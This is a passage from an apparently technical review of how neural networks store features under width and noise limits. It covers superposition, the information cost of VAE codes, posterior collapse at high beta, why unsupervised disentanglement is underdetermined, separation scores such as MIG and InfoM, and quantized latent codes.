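A designer who narrows a layer to remove a rare nuisance may therefore produce a code where the nuisance overlaps the features they meant to keep. In AutoVC, the speaker embedding made the voice less useful to store, but narrowing a layer does not by itself do this for an unwanted feature.

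Overlap can also make a feature seem removed when it is tested with a linear probe. In the code x₁ − x₂, the best linear probe for x₁ explains only half of its variance, however rare the features are, while the ReLU decoder explains nearly all of it when they are rare enough. The gap between linear and nonlinear decoders widens when many features are active at once. Shi and colleagues report that a single linear map can read every combination of k active features only if the code's width is nearly proportional to k². A decoder that searches for the fewest features that explain the code can work with a width proportional to k, up to a logarithmic factor.

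Features that tend to occur together can merge completely. When Elhage and colleagues' network had room for only one of two such features, it stored their sum and discarded their difference. The sum holds some information about both features but can't be used to tell them apart.

*Emergent phases of superposition* (Guo, Liu and Gore, 2026) found that narrowing a layer in the toy model made the network drop features but never freed the rest from interference. The model had 10,000 equally important features, of which about 50 were active at a time. In wide layers, every feature had a vector. As the layer got narrower, interference increased until, below a critical width, the network dropped some features entirely, even though all of them had the same statistics. Storing a feature adds to the loss through interference, which grows as width falls, while dropping it adds a fixed amount. The critical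 width is roughly where the two amounts are equal, and for n features with E active on average, it grows in proportion to E log(n/E). Even below this width, the network always stored more features than it had dimensions, so some interference remained. In further experiments with features of unequal frequency, the network dropped the rarest first.

Features can also share a neuron when a network has enough dimensions to give each feature its own. Shi and colleagues describe work by Lecomte and colleagues (2024) on such networks, in which random starting weights sometimes assigned several features to the same neuron, and penalties or noise during training could preserve that arrangement.

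### Storing features and computing with them

An autoencoder's bottleneck only has to pass features along, but most layers in a classifier or a language model also have to compute new features from old ones, which takes much more width. Adler and Shavit (2024) proved the first lower bounds on that width in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*. If only a few features are active at a time, the number of features that n neurons can represent grows exponentially with n, because an n-dimensional space has room for exponentially many nearly perpendicular directions. But for the tasks Adler and Shavit studied, the number of features that n neurons can compute grows no faster than n²/log n.

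A counting argument gives a lower bound on the number of neurons a layer needs. Suppose one architecture, given suitable weights, must be able to output its m input features in any order. There are m! orders, so the weights need at least log₂(m!) bits to specify one, which is roughly m log₂ m. A layer of n neurons has about n² weights, so if each weight has a fixed number of bits, n must be at least on the order of √(m log m). For a million features, log₂(m!) is about 18.5 million bits, and a single square matrix of 8-bit weights would need about 1,520 neurons to store them.

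Adler and Shavit extend the bound to networks that make some errors and to outputs that are 1 only when both features of a chosen pair are present. They also construct a network that comes close to the bound, and conclude that the bound limits how far one can compress a model without losing accuracy. Shi and colleagues are more cautious because the bound applies to an architecture that must be able to compute every function in a large family, and one particular function may need far fewer neurons.

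These theorems concern what weights can do, and training may not find such weights. Shi and colleagues recount a dispute over a toy network with 50 neurons that had to apply a ReLU separately to each of 100 rare features. Braun and colleagues (2025) interpreted its low loss as evidence that it computed more functions than it had neurons. Bhagat and colleagues (2026) then showed that the set-up had accidentally mixed the features in the target, and that the advantage disappeared without this mixing.

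Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) trained a version without the mixing. Under squared error, the network computed half the features and dropped the rest. Under a fourth-power loss, which penalizes large errors more heavily, it computed all of them approximately, with each feature using 5 to 7 neurons and each neuron serving 10 to 12 features. The width was the same in both cases, so in this experiment the loss determined whether a narrow layer dropped features or had them share neurons.

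### Evidence from trained networks

The results above come from toy models or proofs, and Elhage and colleagues warned that it is "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still calls superposition in large language models a hypothesis. Many neurons in these models respond to several unrelated features, but that can have causes other than superposition, including the accidents of training that Lecomte and colleagues studied.

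Some of the evidence from language models is indirect. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) uses a toy model to predict that loss falls in proportion to 1/width (an exponent of 1) when features overlap strongly. The fitted exponent for open-weight language models was 0.91 ± 0.04. Shi and colleagues consider the match a reason for further tests, since it doesn't show that interference causes the loss.

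Experiments that make a trained network narrower are more informative. Guo and colleagues cite Sarkar and Deka (2026), who trained narrow models to imitate a language model. Below a critical width of the same form, E log(n/E), the loss could not fall below a floor, which they attribute to dropped features. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) took a layer of 8,192 neurons from a language model designed so that few neurons are active at a time, and trained an ordinary layer of 1,024 neurons to imitate it. The small layer reproduced the outputs with a normalized squared error of 0.078. It therefore preserved most of the original layer's function with an eighth of the neurons, although a low average error could hide the loss of rare features.

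*Exploring Superposition and Interference in State-of-the-Art Low-Parameter Vision Models* (2025) changes the activation function in the narrow bottlenecks of small image networks to reduce interference. It does not try to eliminate interference, on the grounds that doing so would reduce performance to that of a linear network. *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters* (2025) spreads a fixed number of weights over more neurons, which reduces interference and improves task performance.

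A designer can also estimate whether a layer is too narrow for its features. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) uses a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a layer's activity into many rarely active features, to measure how the activity is distributed among them. If the distribution has an entropy of H nats, the effective number of features is e^H, and rare and weak features count for less. When this number exceeds the number of neurons, some features must overlap. The estimate depends on the accuracy of the sparse autoencoder's list of features, and Shi and colleagues note that these tools can split one feature of the network into several.

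## Limiting information with noise: which features are encoded first

A narrow layer limits how many numbers a network can use but not how precisely it can use them. Noise limits the precision. In a variational autoencoder (VAE), the encoder computes two numbers for each dimension of the code, a mean μ and a noise variance σ², and the decoder receives

z = μ + σε

where ε is a fresh random draw from the standard normal distribution, the Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. Each dimension is therefore a noisy channel. The training loss charges for what the channel can carry, and because the network learns both numbers, it can use some channels heavily and leave others silent.

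### What a dimension costs

The charge is a Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Here it compares the distribution of z for a given input with the standard normal. For one dimension it comes to

KL = ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²)

in nats. A dimension with μ = 0 and σ² = 1 for every input costs nothing, and the decoder gets pure noise from it. To send information, the encoder has to give different inputs different means, which raises μ², and it can send more by reducing the noise, which raises −ln σ². The μ² term also stops the encoder from drowning out the noise by scaling up its outputs.

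Suppose the noise variance is 0.25 for every input, and the means average zero with a variance of 0.75. The average cost is

½(0.75 + 0.25 − 1 − ln 0.25) = ½ ln 4 = 0.693 nats

or 1 bit. If the means follow a Gaussian distribution, this is exactly the rate, since ½ log₂(1 + 0.75/0.25) is also 1 bit. In general the average cost is only an upper bound on the rate. If half the inputs had a mean of 0.87 and the other half −0.87, the cost would be the same, but the channel would carry about 0.85 bits. A mean of 1 for every input, with σ² = 1, costs half a nat and carries nothing.

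Noise also affects how the encoder arranges its codes. In *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE*, Burgess, Higgins and colleagues (2018) point out that confusing nearby codes does the least damage if their inputs look alike. The packed number 0.abc from the three-bit example doesn't keep similar inputs together, because the neighbors 0.011 and 0.100 differ in all three bits.

### Setting a price or a budget

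The β-VAE, an earlier method by several of the same researchers, multiplies the charge by a constant:

L = reconstruction loss + β · KL

The reconstruction loss is the negative log of the probability that the decoder assigns to the true input, so it is also in nats. An ordinary VAE has β = 1. A larger β penalizes each nat in the code more heavily, whereas in Tishby and colleagues' formula it penalizes each nat less. As the penalty rises, dimensions that don't reduce the reconstruction loss enough to offset it stop carrying information. In Shi (2026), *Soft-Constrained Optimization of Latent Space in Variational Autoencoders*, a ten-dimensional code for pictures of simple shapes had six active dimensions at β = 1 and five at β = 4, in one training run each.

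With a fixed price, the designer can't tell in advance how much information the code will carry. Burgess and colleagues therefore set a budget C, in nats:

L = reconstruction loss + γ · |KL − C|

They raised C steadily during training and set γ to 1,000, so that missing the budget by even one nat in either direction was almost never worth the penalty. The penalty for falling short also keeps the whole code from collapsing to the prior. *A Rate-Distortion Perspective on the Emergence of Number Sense* (2025) uses a fixed budget because a powerful decoder can otherwise learn to ignore the code. But the budget constrains the KL divergence, which can be large even when the code carries no information, as in the example of the constant mean. Only the reconstruction loss trains the network to use the budget for information.

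### The order in which features appear

Burgess and colleagues tested which factors a model encodes as its information budget grows. They used dSprites, a dataset of white squares, ellipses and hearts on a black background that vary in position, size and rotation. The model received the true factors of each picture directly, with no learned encoder. It multiplied each factor by a learned number, added noise of a learned strength, and passed the results to a decoder that drew the picture. The experiment therefore shows how a network divides its budget among known factors, but doesn't test whether it would discover them.

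They raised C from 0.5 to 25 nats in a single training run. Below 5 nats, only horizontal and vertical position received capacity, in equal shares. Scale began to receive some at about 6 nats. In their sample reconstructions, the decoder got only the position right at 3.1 nats, added the scale at 7.3, the shape at 15.4, and the rotation at 23.8.

The early reconstructions were blurred, as expected with 3.1 nats, or 1.55 per coordinate. For a Gaussian variable, 1.55 nats leaves a typical error of e^(−1.55), or 21 percent, of the standard deviation. That is about 2 of the 32 possible positions along each axis.

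The later figures overstate the information in the code. The dataset has 3 shapes, 6 sizes, 40 rotations and 32 × 32 positions, which makes 737,280 pictures, so no code can carry more than ln 737,280 = 13.5 nats about which picture it encodes. When the figure is 23.8 nats, at least 10 of them are not information about the picture. Gaussian channels are inefficient at sending one of a few discrete values, and the penalty forces the network to use its full capacity regardless.

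Pixel error determines the order in which features are encoded. If the decoder draws a shape a few pixels from its true position, many pixels are wrong, but if it draws an ellipse instead of a square of the same size, only the edges are wrong. Each nat therefore goes to whichever factor currently reduces the error most. Once position has received enough nats, encoding it more precisely reduces the error less than encoding a first rough value for scale.

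Laversanne-Finot, Péré and Oudeyer (2018), in *Curiosity Driven Exploration of Learned Disentangled Goal Spaces*, saw the same effect with a learned encoder. Their images showed two balls of different sizes, one of which a simulated robot arm could pick up. As they raised the information budget from 0 to 12 nats, the network tended to encode the position of the larger ball first, because errors in its position affect more pixels. Which ball the arm could move mattered for the robot's task, but the loss did not account for it. By the same logic, a code for street scenes would represent the color of the sky before the color of a traffic light.

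Burgess and colleagues also applied the growing budget to a learned encoder on a colored version of dSprites. Position again received the most capacity, followed by scale, shape and rotation. Color came last, although a person would notice it at once. In that run, each dimension mostly controlled one factor, but the budget alone doesn't guarantee this.

### An exact threshold

The division of capacity can be worked out exactly if the data are Gaussian and the encoder and decoder are linear. Suppose the decoder assumes a fixed noise variance s² in its output, so that the reconstruction loss is the squared error divided by 2s². In a direction where the data have variance L, reducing the squared error to D takes at least ½ ln(L/D) nats. The loss from that direction is then

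D/(2s²) + (β/2) ln(L/D)

which is lowest at D = βs². The network keeps a direction only if its variance exceeds βs², and that direction then carries

½ ln(L/(βs²)) nats

A direction with less variance than βs² isn't worth its price, and its channel falls silent. With three directions of variance 9, 4 and 1, and s² = 0.5, the code carries these amounts, in nats:

| β | βs² | Variance 9 | Variance 4 | Variance 1 | Total |
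|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.45 | 1.04 | 0.35 | 2.83 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.75 | 0.35 | 0 | 1.10 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.29 | 0 | 0 | 0.29 |
| 20 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The table shows the same stages as the dSprites experiment when read from the bottom up. The first 0.41 nats of capacity all go to the direction with variance 9, until its remaining error falls to 4. The first two directions then share the additional capacity equally until both errors fall to 1, which takes a total of 1.79 nats. At that point, the third direction starts to receive capacity too.

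The variances depend on the units of measurement. If the third direction were a length in meters, converting it to decimeters would raise its variance from 1 to 100, and the network would encode it first. A designer can use this by giving more weight in the reconstruction loss to the features that matter.

*Posterior Collapse of a Linear Latent Variable Model* (Wang and Ziyin, 2022) proves the threshold for linear networks, including ones that predict a target other than the input. *High-dimensional Asymptotics of VAEs* (2023) finds a matching threshold for data made of a signal plus background noise, where the code collapses once β reaches the sum of the two variances. Because β and the decoder's noise variance s² appear only as a product, readers can tell little about the strength of compression from a published β alone.

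In Wang and Ziyin's equations, fixing the encoder's noise variance σ² at 0.25, instead of letting the network learn it, lowers the threshold to a quarter of βs². They nevertheless attribute collapse to the penalty on the means, while *Beyond Vanilla Variational Autoencoders* (2023) lists learned encoder noise among the causes. The two accounts are compatible, since the μ² term discourages encoding a weak signal and the learned noise then increases and masks it.

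Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Posterior Collapse as a Phase Transition in Variational Autoencoders*, extend the condition for complete collapse to nonlinear networks. They trained networks with two hidden layers in both the encoder and the decoder on synthetic data whose largest variance was 1. With β = 1, the code stopped carrying information about the input once the decoder's noise variance exceeded 1, as predicted.

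Their condition determines when collapse is stable, meaning that no small change to the network lowers the loss. A larger change still might, particularly for rare features. Suppose a feature is 10 for 1 percent of inputs and 0 for the rest, giving it a variance of 0.99, and βs² is 2. A linear network does not encode this feature. A nonlinear encoder can transmit nothing when the feature is absent and set the channel's mean to 5 when it is present. This uses 12.5 nats for 1 percent of inputs, or 0.125 nats on average, and reduces the squared error to below 0.1. The feature's total contribution to the loss falls by more than 40 percent. Rare features, which can share a narrow layer with little interference, can therefore also remain encoded under noise that would eliminate a common feature of the same variance.

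### Collapse at high β

With a fixed s², raising β removes directions from the code one at a time. The loss can be far more abrupt if the decoder learns its own noise. In *Mutual Information Collapse Explains Disentanglement Failure in β-VAEs*, Vu, Wan and Wei (2026) studied a linear Gaussian model whose decoder learns a full covariance matrix, and so a separate noise level for every direction. They proved that for any β above 1, repeatedly updating the encoder and decoder to satisfy the conditions for an optimum leads to a code that carries no information. Each round divides the ratio of the encoder's weights to its noise variance by β, so with β = 2, ten rounds shrink that ratio about a thousandfold.

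A decoder that learns its noise variance s² sets it equal to the remaining error D, so its reconstruction loss becomes ½ ln D plus a constant. Encoding one more nat about a direction then lowers the reconstruction loss by exactly one nat but adds β nats to the information penalty, so it increases the total loss whenever β is above 1. The decoder doesn't need the code, because its noise alone can reproduce the spread of the data.

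The theorem depends on each direction having its own noise level. If the decoder instead learns a single s² for all three directions in the table, the best s² at β = 1.2 is 5/3. This puts the threshold at 2, and the code carries as much information as in the row for β = 4. The code collapses completely only when β reaches about 1.9. Wang and Ziyin likewise found that learning the decoder's noise does not always cause collapse or always prevent it.

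Vu and colleagues checked the theorem on 100-dimensional data generated by 5 factors, using 50 random initializations per setting. Information about the factors vanished above β = 1, whether they iterated the equations or used ordinary gradient training.

They also trained convolutional networks on dSprites, rendered 3D scenes, and photographs of a robot arm, with β from 1 to 256 and ten runs per setting. They measured separation with two standard scores that compare the most informative dimension for each factor with the second most informative. Both scores peaked at intermediate values of β and then declined, most strongly on the photographs. A low score at high β may mean that the code is empty rather than mixed, since an empty code and a thoroughly mixed one both score zero.

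The theorem doesn't directly explain this gradual decline, because the image decoders output a probability for each pixel and have no noise variance to learn. Features dropping out one after another as the penalty on information rises, as in the table, would explain it at least as well.

Vu and colleagues propose adding a second reconstruction term, λ times the squared error, to the loss. Their equations imply that, with this term, the linear model encodes a direction if its variance exceeds (β − 1)/(2λ). With β = 32 and λ = 8, the threshold is 1.94, so the directions with variances 9 and 4 are encoded, whereas the original loss would encode none of the directions. In the image experiments, they trained each network without the term for 150,000 steps and with it for another 50,000. The added term improved reconstruction and stabilized the separation scores at high β.

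They describe this as decoupling the pressure toward separation from the loss of information. But when s² is fixed, adding the term is equivalent to dividing β by 1 + 2λs², so a smaller β would give the same code. In the linear model, the term has a distinct effect only because the decoder learns its noise level. For the image networks, a gain at the same nominal β may partly reflect weaker compression.

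Other ways of admitting more information can give different results from lowering β. *λ-VAE* (2026), whose λ is an unrelated setting, reduces the noise in each dimension and leaves β unchanged. On pictures of handwritten characters, it and a β-VAE with β = 0.5 reached nearly the same capacity, 37.4 and 38.4 nats by a measure based on signal and noise, but the λ-VAE modeled the pictures better, at 0.203 bits per pixel compared with 0.242. In the β-VAE, the means had spread out, and the overall distribution of codes had moved away from the standard normal distribution that the decoder's model assumes.

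## Why a limit on information does not by itself separate features

Burgess and colleagues gradually raised the information limit and got a code in which each dimension mostly controlled one factor. The limit can't fully explain this result, because mixing a code's dimensions need not change how much information it carries. The three-bit example showed this for binary digits, and the same holds for the continuous codes of a VAE.

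### The impossibility result

Suppose two independent factors, z₁ and z₂, each follow the standard normal distribution, and a code stores one in each dimension. Rotating the code by 45 degrees gives

u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2

u₂ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2

The new numbers are again standard normal and independent of each other, but each depends equally on both factors. A decoder that rotates the code back produces the same images as before. The two codes also carry the same information about the input, because the rotation is one-to-one. A loss that depends only on reconstruction and information therefore has the same value for both codes.

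In *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020) prove more generally that, for any set of two or more independent continuous factors, infinitely many one-to-one transformations preserve the factors' joint distribution while making every new coordinate depend on every old one. The factors need not be Gaussian. If they are uniform, for example, one can convert each to a Gaussian, rotate, and convert back.

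Either set of coordinates could have generated the same data, so a method that uses only the data cannot determine which set to recover. A code that separates one set mixes the other. Locatello and colleagues conclude that separating factors without labels requires assumptions about both the model and the data. The model has to be biased toward one of the many codes that fit, and the data have to be of a kind for which that code matches the true factors.

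### Penalizing dependence between dimensions

Several methods try to supply the missing preference by making the dimensions of the code statistically independent. They start from the KL charge of the VAE, whose average over the data splits into three parts:

average KL = I(X;Z) + total correlation + Σ KL(dimension j, standard normal)

The total correlation measures how far the dimensions are from being independent, and is zero when they are. The last term measures how far each dimension's overall distribution is from the standard normal. A β-VAE multiplies all three terms by β. FactorVAE and β-TCVAE add an extra penalty on the total correlation alone, so they can discourage dependence without increasing the penalty on information. FactorVAE estimates the total correlation with a classifier that learns to distinguish real codes from codes whose dimensions come from different inputs.

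In the rotated code above, the total correlation is zero, so this penalty can't distinguish it from the original.

The penalty also applies to the noisy code, whereas researchers usually take the noiseless means as the representation. Locatello and colleagues found that strengthening the regularization in β-VAE and β-TCVAE reduced the total correlation of the noisy codes but increased that of the means. This can happen because noise can hide dependence between the means. If two means have variances of 0.1 and a correlation of 0.9, adding independent noise of variance 0.9 to each lowers the correlation to 0.09. For Gaussian variables, the total correlation falls from 0.83 to 0.004 nats, although the means haven't changed.

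### Scoring separation

Researchers measure separation on datasets with known factors by comparing each factor with each dimension of the code. To compute the mutual information gap (MIG), they find the two dimensions that carry the most information about each factor, divide the difference between those two amounts of information by the factor's entropy, and average the results over all factors. MIG is high when each factor is encoded in a single dimension.

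*Disentanglement via Latent Quantization* (Hsu, Dorrell and colleagues, 2023) proposes a score called InfoM, which measures how close each dimension comes to carrying only one factor. For each dimension, it divides the information about the best-represented factor by the sum of the information about every factor. It then averages these ratios over the active dimensions and rescales the result to run from 0 to 1. The disentanglement score of the older DCI framework measures a similar property, based on how heavily a trained predictor relies on each dimension.

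The difference matters even for two independent fair bits, a and b:

| Code | MIG | InfoM |
|---|---|---|
| (a, b) | 1 | 1 |
| (a, a, b) | 0.5 | 1 |
| (2a + b, constant) | 1 | 0 |

MIG gives a perfect score to a code that encodes both factors in one number and penalizes a harmless duplicate. For the rotated Gaussian code, both scores are zero.

Scores can also rank trained networks differently. Locatello and colleagues show two models of rendered scenes whose dimensions look about equally well separated when each is varied in turn. The first scores higher on MIG (0.66 against 0.33), but the second scores higher on DCI (0.94 against 0.77).

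### How much the method matters

Locatello and colleagues compared six methods: β-VAE, Burgess and colleagues' growing budget, FactorVAE, β-TCVAE, and two versions of DIP-VAE, which penalizes correlations between dimensions. They trained each method with six regularization strengths and 50 random seeds on eight image datasets, for a total of 14,400 models. All the models had the same architecture and a ten-dimensional code.

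The choice of method explained 37 percent of the variance in the separation scores, averaged over datasets. Method and strength together explained 59 percent, which leaves 41 percent to the random seed. A run with a poor setting and a good seed often beat a run with a good setting and a bad seed. The paper concludes that the method matters less than the seed and the strength. That is true of the two combined, but the strength alone adds only 22 percentage points, which is less than the method explains.

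This variation matters because the good runs are hard to recognize. Reconstruction error, the KL term and the total correlation showed no consistent relationship with the separation scores, and computing the scores themselves requires labels. The researchers also chose a method and regularization strength by their score in one run and reused them in others. With a new seed but the same dataset and score, the choice matched or beat a random one 82 percent of the time. This fell to 60 percent on a different dataset, and to 53 percent when the score was also different, which is only slightly better than chance.

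They also did not find that models with higher scores reliably let later classifiers learn from fewer examples, which was one of the main reasons for wanting separation.

### Why noise can favor separate dimensions

How well a VAE separates factors depends heavily on the random seed, but many VAEs still separate them far better than a random rotation would. One reason is that the encoder in a standard VAE adds noise to each dimension independently. This is called a diagonal noise model because the covariance matrix of the noise is zero off the diagonal.

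In the linear example from the previous section, suppose two directions have variances 9 and 4, the decoder noise variance is 0.5, and β = 1. If each direction has its own dimension, the best noise variances are 0.5/9 = 1/18 and 0.5/4 = 1/8. After a rotation by 45 degrees, the ideal noise would be correlated across the two dimensions, which a diagonal model can't produce. Its best noise variance is 1/13 in each dimension, and the total loss rises by ln(13/12), or 0.08 nats per input. Training therefore slightly favors the unrotated code.

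If both directions had a variance of 9, the ideal noise would be equal in all directions and rotation would carry no penalty. The preference therefore depends on the factors needing different precision.

In a nonlinear network, the same pressure acts locally. A slight change to one number in the code moves the decoder's output in some direction, and diagonal noise pushes the directions for different numbers toward being orthogonal. For images, orthogonal roughly means that the pixel changes don't overlap, or that their overlaps cancel. Changing a wall's color and changing the floor's color are orthogonal because they affect different pixels. *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer, 2026) credits the formal proofs of this effect to Reizinger and colleagues (2022) and Allen (2024).

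They also argue that independence penalties can't explain the separation on their own. A normalizing flow is an invertible network that learns to turn data into a simple distribution, usually independent Gaussians. Its training loss contains the same total-correlation term as a VAE's, yet ordinary flows don't separate factors. The comparison is suggestive, but flows differ from VAEs in other ways, such as having no bottleneck. An invertible network needs as many outputs as inputs.

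Simon and colleagues therefore ran a more direct test. They replaced the diagonal noise of a β-VAE with a more flexible distribution produced by a flow, and left the rest of the model and its training the same. The table gives averages over ten seeds:

| | β-VAE | β-VAE, flow noise | FactorVAE | β-TCVAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites, DCI | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| dSprites, MIG | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.18 |
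| Shapes3D, DCI | 0.53 | 0.18 | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| Shapes3D, MIG | 0.23 | 0.06 | 0.30 | 0.29 |

(Shapes3D consists of rendered rooms with a single object, and its factors include the colors of the floor, wall and object.) Separation fell sharply without diagonal noise, even though the more flexible model could match the independent prior better. Part of the drop may come from the flow itself, which can mix the dimensions of the code directly. The last two columns also suggest that penalizing dependence helps when the noise is diagonal, although the spread between seeds is large, so independence seems to help separation without being enough to produce it.

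Simon and colleagues also prove that orthogonality can make the factors recoverable. If the true factors are independent, at most one is Gaussian, and each affects the data in a direction orthogonal to the others, then any model with the same properties that fits the data recovers them, although their order may differ and each may be measured on a different, possibly nonlinear, scale. The proof also needs a technical condition on how the directions vary together. Two Gaussian factors remain ambiguous, as in the rotation example. The result relies on an explicit assumption about the model and the data, which is what Locatello and colleagues asked for, although Simon and colleagues present it as a challenge to the impossibility result.

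### Limiting the form of a code

Another way to favor separate dimensions is to restrict which values a code can take. Vector quantization, which several of the voice-conversion systems use, does this by choosing each whole vector from a codebook. A codebook with 512 entries allows at most 9 bits per vector, but nothing ties any part of the vector to a particular factor.

Latent quantization gives each dimension its own short list of values. With ten dimensions and eight values each, the code can take 8¹⁰ forms and carry at most 30 bits. The lists hold only 80 numbers in total, while a single vector codebook with the same capacity would need over a billion entries. Because the decoder repeatedly receives the same few values in each dimension, combined with many different values in the others, training favors giving each value a consistent meaning.

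The grid doesn't force the model to separate features. Two binary dimensions still allow all 24 labelings from the three-bit example, including (a xor b, b). Hsu and colleagues therefore combine the grid with unusually strong weight decay, which penalizes large weights, because they conjecture that the simplest mapping from a grid to the data is close to the true one.

Their model, QLAE, is an otherwise ordinary autoencoder that rounds each number in the code to the nearest value on a list for that dimension. Rounding blocks gradients, since a tiny change in the encoder's output usually leaves the rounded value the same. Training therefore computes gradients as if rounding left the number unchanged, and two extra loss terms pull the encoder's outputs and the listed values toward each other.

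On four image datasets, QLAE had an average InfoM of 0.76, compared with 0.59 for a β-VAE and 0.40 for an autoencoder without quantization. Its DCI score was 0.59, compared with 0.37 for the β-VAE. Without weight decay, QLAE's InfoM fell to 0.63, so the grid accounts for only part of its lead over the β-VAE. When all dimensions shared one list of values, its InfoM fell to 0.68.

These gains can't come from a tight limit on total information. QLAE used ten values per dimension and twice as many dimensions as factors. For Shapes3D, which has six factors, that gives twelve dimensions and 39.9 bits of capacity, while 18.9 bits are enough to identify any of the dataset's 480,000 images. The constraint comes from the limit of 3.3 bits per dimension, which stops the encoder from packing several detailed factors into one dimension.

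*Tripod* (Hsu, Hamid and colleagues, 2024) uses a simpler version called finite scalar quantization. The model squashes each encoder output into the range from −1 to 1 and rounds it to one of 12 evenly spaced values. Because these values are fixed, the two extra loss terms are unnecessary. Tripod also adds two penalties, one for dependence between dimensions and one for cases where changing one dimension alters how another affects the decoder's output.

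Tripod reached an average InfoM of 0.78. Removing the penalty on dependence lowered it to 0.73, and removing the penalty on interactions lowered it to 0.70. The largest drop, to 0.56, came from allowing 144 values per dimension instead of 12, which doubles each dimension's capacity from 3.6 to 7.2 bits.

*Disentanglement with Factor Quantized Variational Autoencoders* (Baykal, Kandemir and Unal, 2024) describes FactorQVAE, a model that uses one list of values for all dimensions and adds FactorVAE's penalty on total correlation. On Shapes3D, the penalty raised InfoM from 0.69 to 0.84. The table compares the InfoM scores from all three papers on the datasets they share. Isaac3D contains rendered scenes with a robot arm, and MPI3D contains images of a real robot arm.

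| Paper | Method | Shapes3D | Isaac3D | MPI3D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hsu and colleagues, 2023 | β-VAE | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| | QLAE | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.61 |
| Hsu and colleagues, 2024 | β-TCVAE | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.45 |
| | QLAE | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.52 |
| | Tripod | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| Baykal and colleagues, 2024 | β-VAE | 0.62 | 0.49 | 0.39 |
| | QLAE | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.31 |
| | FactorQVAE | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.33 |

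Quantized codes usually do better within each paper. The exception is MPI3D in the last paper, where the β-VAE has the higher InfoM but FactorQVAE has the higher DCI score (0.46 compared with 0.36). QLAE's score on Shapes3D ranges from 0.71 to 0.95 across papers, a spread as wide as many of the differences between methods.

FactorQVAE also reconstructed images more accurately than the β-VAE on all three datasets, with less than half the squared error on Shapes3D. Better separation therefore didn't require poorer reconstruction, although it often does when a designer raises β.

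These results look better than a user without labels could expect, for two reasons. For Tripod and its competitors, Hsu and colleagues tuned the settings for each dataset and reported results from the point in each training run with the best InfoM, and computing InfoM requires knowing the true factors. The factors in these datasets also take a limited number of discrete values and appear in every combination, so they already form a grid like the one in the model. The QLAE paper raises this concern and admits that its authors don't know why the method works so well.

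### Suppressing dimensions or reorganizing them

A higher price on information and a penalty on dependence can lead to similar scores by different routes. Roy, Misra and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-Level Causal Intervention Framework for Mechanistic Interpretability in Variational Autoencoders*, compared them by changing one dimension of the code at a time and measuring how much the decoder's output changed. The following table gives this effect, averaged over dimensions, together with a separation score (DCI for the first two datasets and MIG for MPI3D):

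| | Standard VAE | β-VAE | FactorVAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites, effect | 8.23 | 5.02 | 7.69 |
| dSprites, separation | 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.10 |
| Shapes3D, effect | 22.8 | 18.8 | 21.3 |
| Shapes3D, separation | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| MPI3D, effect | 4.72 | 2.62 | 4.66 |
| MPI3D, separation | 0.085 | 0.049 | 0.079 |

On dSprites, the β-VAE drove the information in some dimensions close to zero, which accounts for its weaker average effect. FactorVAE's average effect was nearly as large as a standard VAE's. Roy and colleagues infer that FactorVAE reorganizes information among the dimensions instead of suppressing some of them, though the average effect doesn't directly measure where information moved.

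Suppression improved separation on dSprites and Shapes3D but reduced it on MPI3D. The study's explanation is that a ten-dimensional code has more spare dimensions when the data has five or six factors than when it has seven, as MPI3D does. Its results don't fully support this, because the β-VAE also lowered the DCI score on SmallNORB, a set of toy photographs with only five factors. FactorVAE was less harmful on MPI3D but gave almost no improvement on dSprites. Each combination had only three seeds. The penalties also had the same strength on every dataset, so tuning them might change how the methods rank.

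### Correlated factors

These penalties on dependence all rely on the true factors being independent. If they aren't, the penalty can favor a code that mixes them. Suppose a and b are each 0 or 1 with equal probability, but agree 90 percent of the time. The separated code (a, b) has a total correlation of 0.53 bits, while the mixed code (a, a xor b) has zero, because whether the two bits disagree is independent of a. Both codes determine a and b, so a penalty on total correlation favors the mixed one.

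The scores also fail. InfoM gives the perfectly separated code only 0.31, because each digit also carries information about the other factor. *Rethinking Disentanglement under Dependent Factors of Variation* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2024) illustrates the problem with fruit. Anyone who knows that a fruit is shaped like a banana can guess that it is yellow, so even a code for shape alone carries information about color.

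They propose a definition that allows for this. Part Zⱼ of a code correctly represents factor Yᵢ if

I(Zⱼ;X|Yᵢ) = 0 and I(Yᵢ;X|Zⱼ) = 0

The first condition means that, once the factor is known, this part of the code gives no further information about the input. The second means that this part contains all the information the input gives about the factor. The code (a, b) satisfies both conditions. In (a, a xor b), the second digit violates both as a representation of b, because it gives 0.47 bits of information about a once b is known, and by itself it gives no information about b.

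This definition treats each factor as a separate target, so checking it requires labels for the factors. Simon and colleagues offer a criterion that doesn't require labels. They extend their theorem to dependent factors, provided that each has a limited range and every combination of values can occur, however rarely. Orthogonality alone would not be enough. For example, the position of a ball on a rectangular field can be described by horizontal and vertical coordinates or by distance and angle from the center, and in both cases changing either number moves the ball in a direction orthogonal to the other. But only the horizontal and vertical coordinates can occur in every combination, because the largest distances occur only at angles toward the corners.

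The theorem was tested by training 720 flows on simulated data with three, six or nine factors. Flows without the orthogonality constraint failed to recover the factors. Flows with it often came close to perfect recovery, and did about as well with dependent factors as with independent ones. The simulated data were designed to satisfy the theorem's assumptions. A collection of fruit photographs with no yellow strawberries would violate them, because one combination of fruit and color never occurs.

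## Replacing reconstruction with prediction

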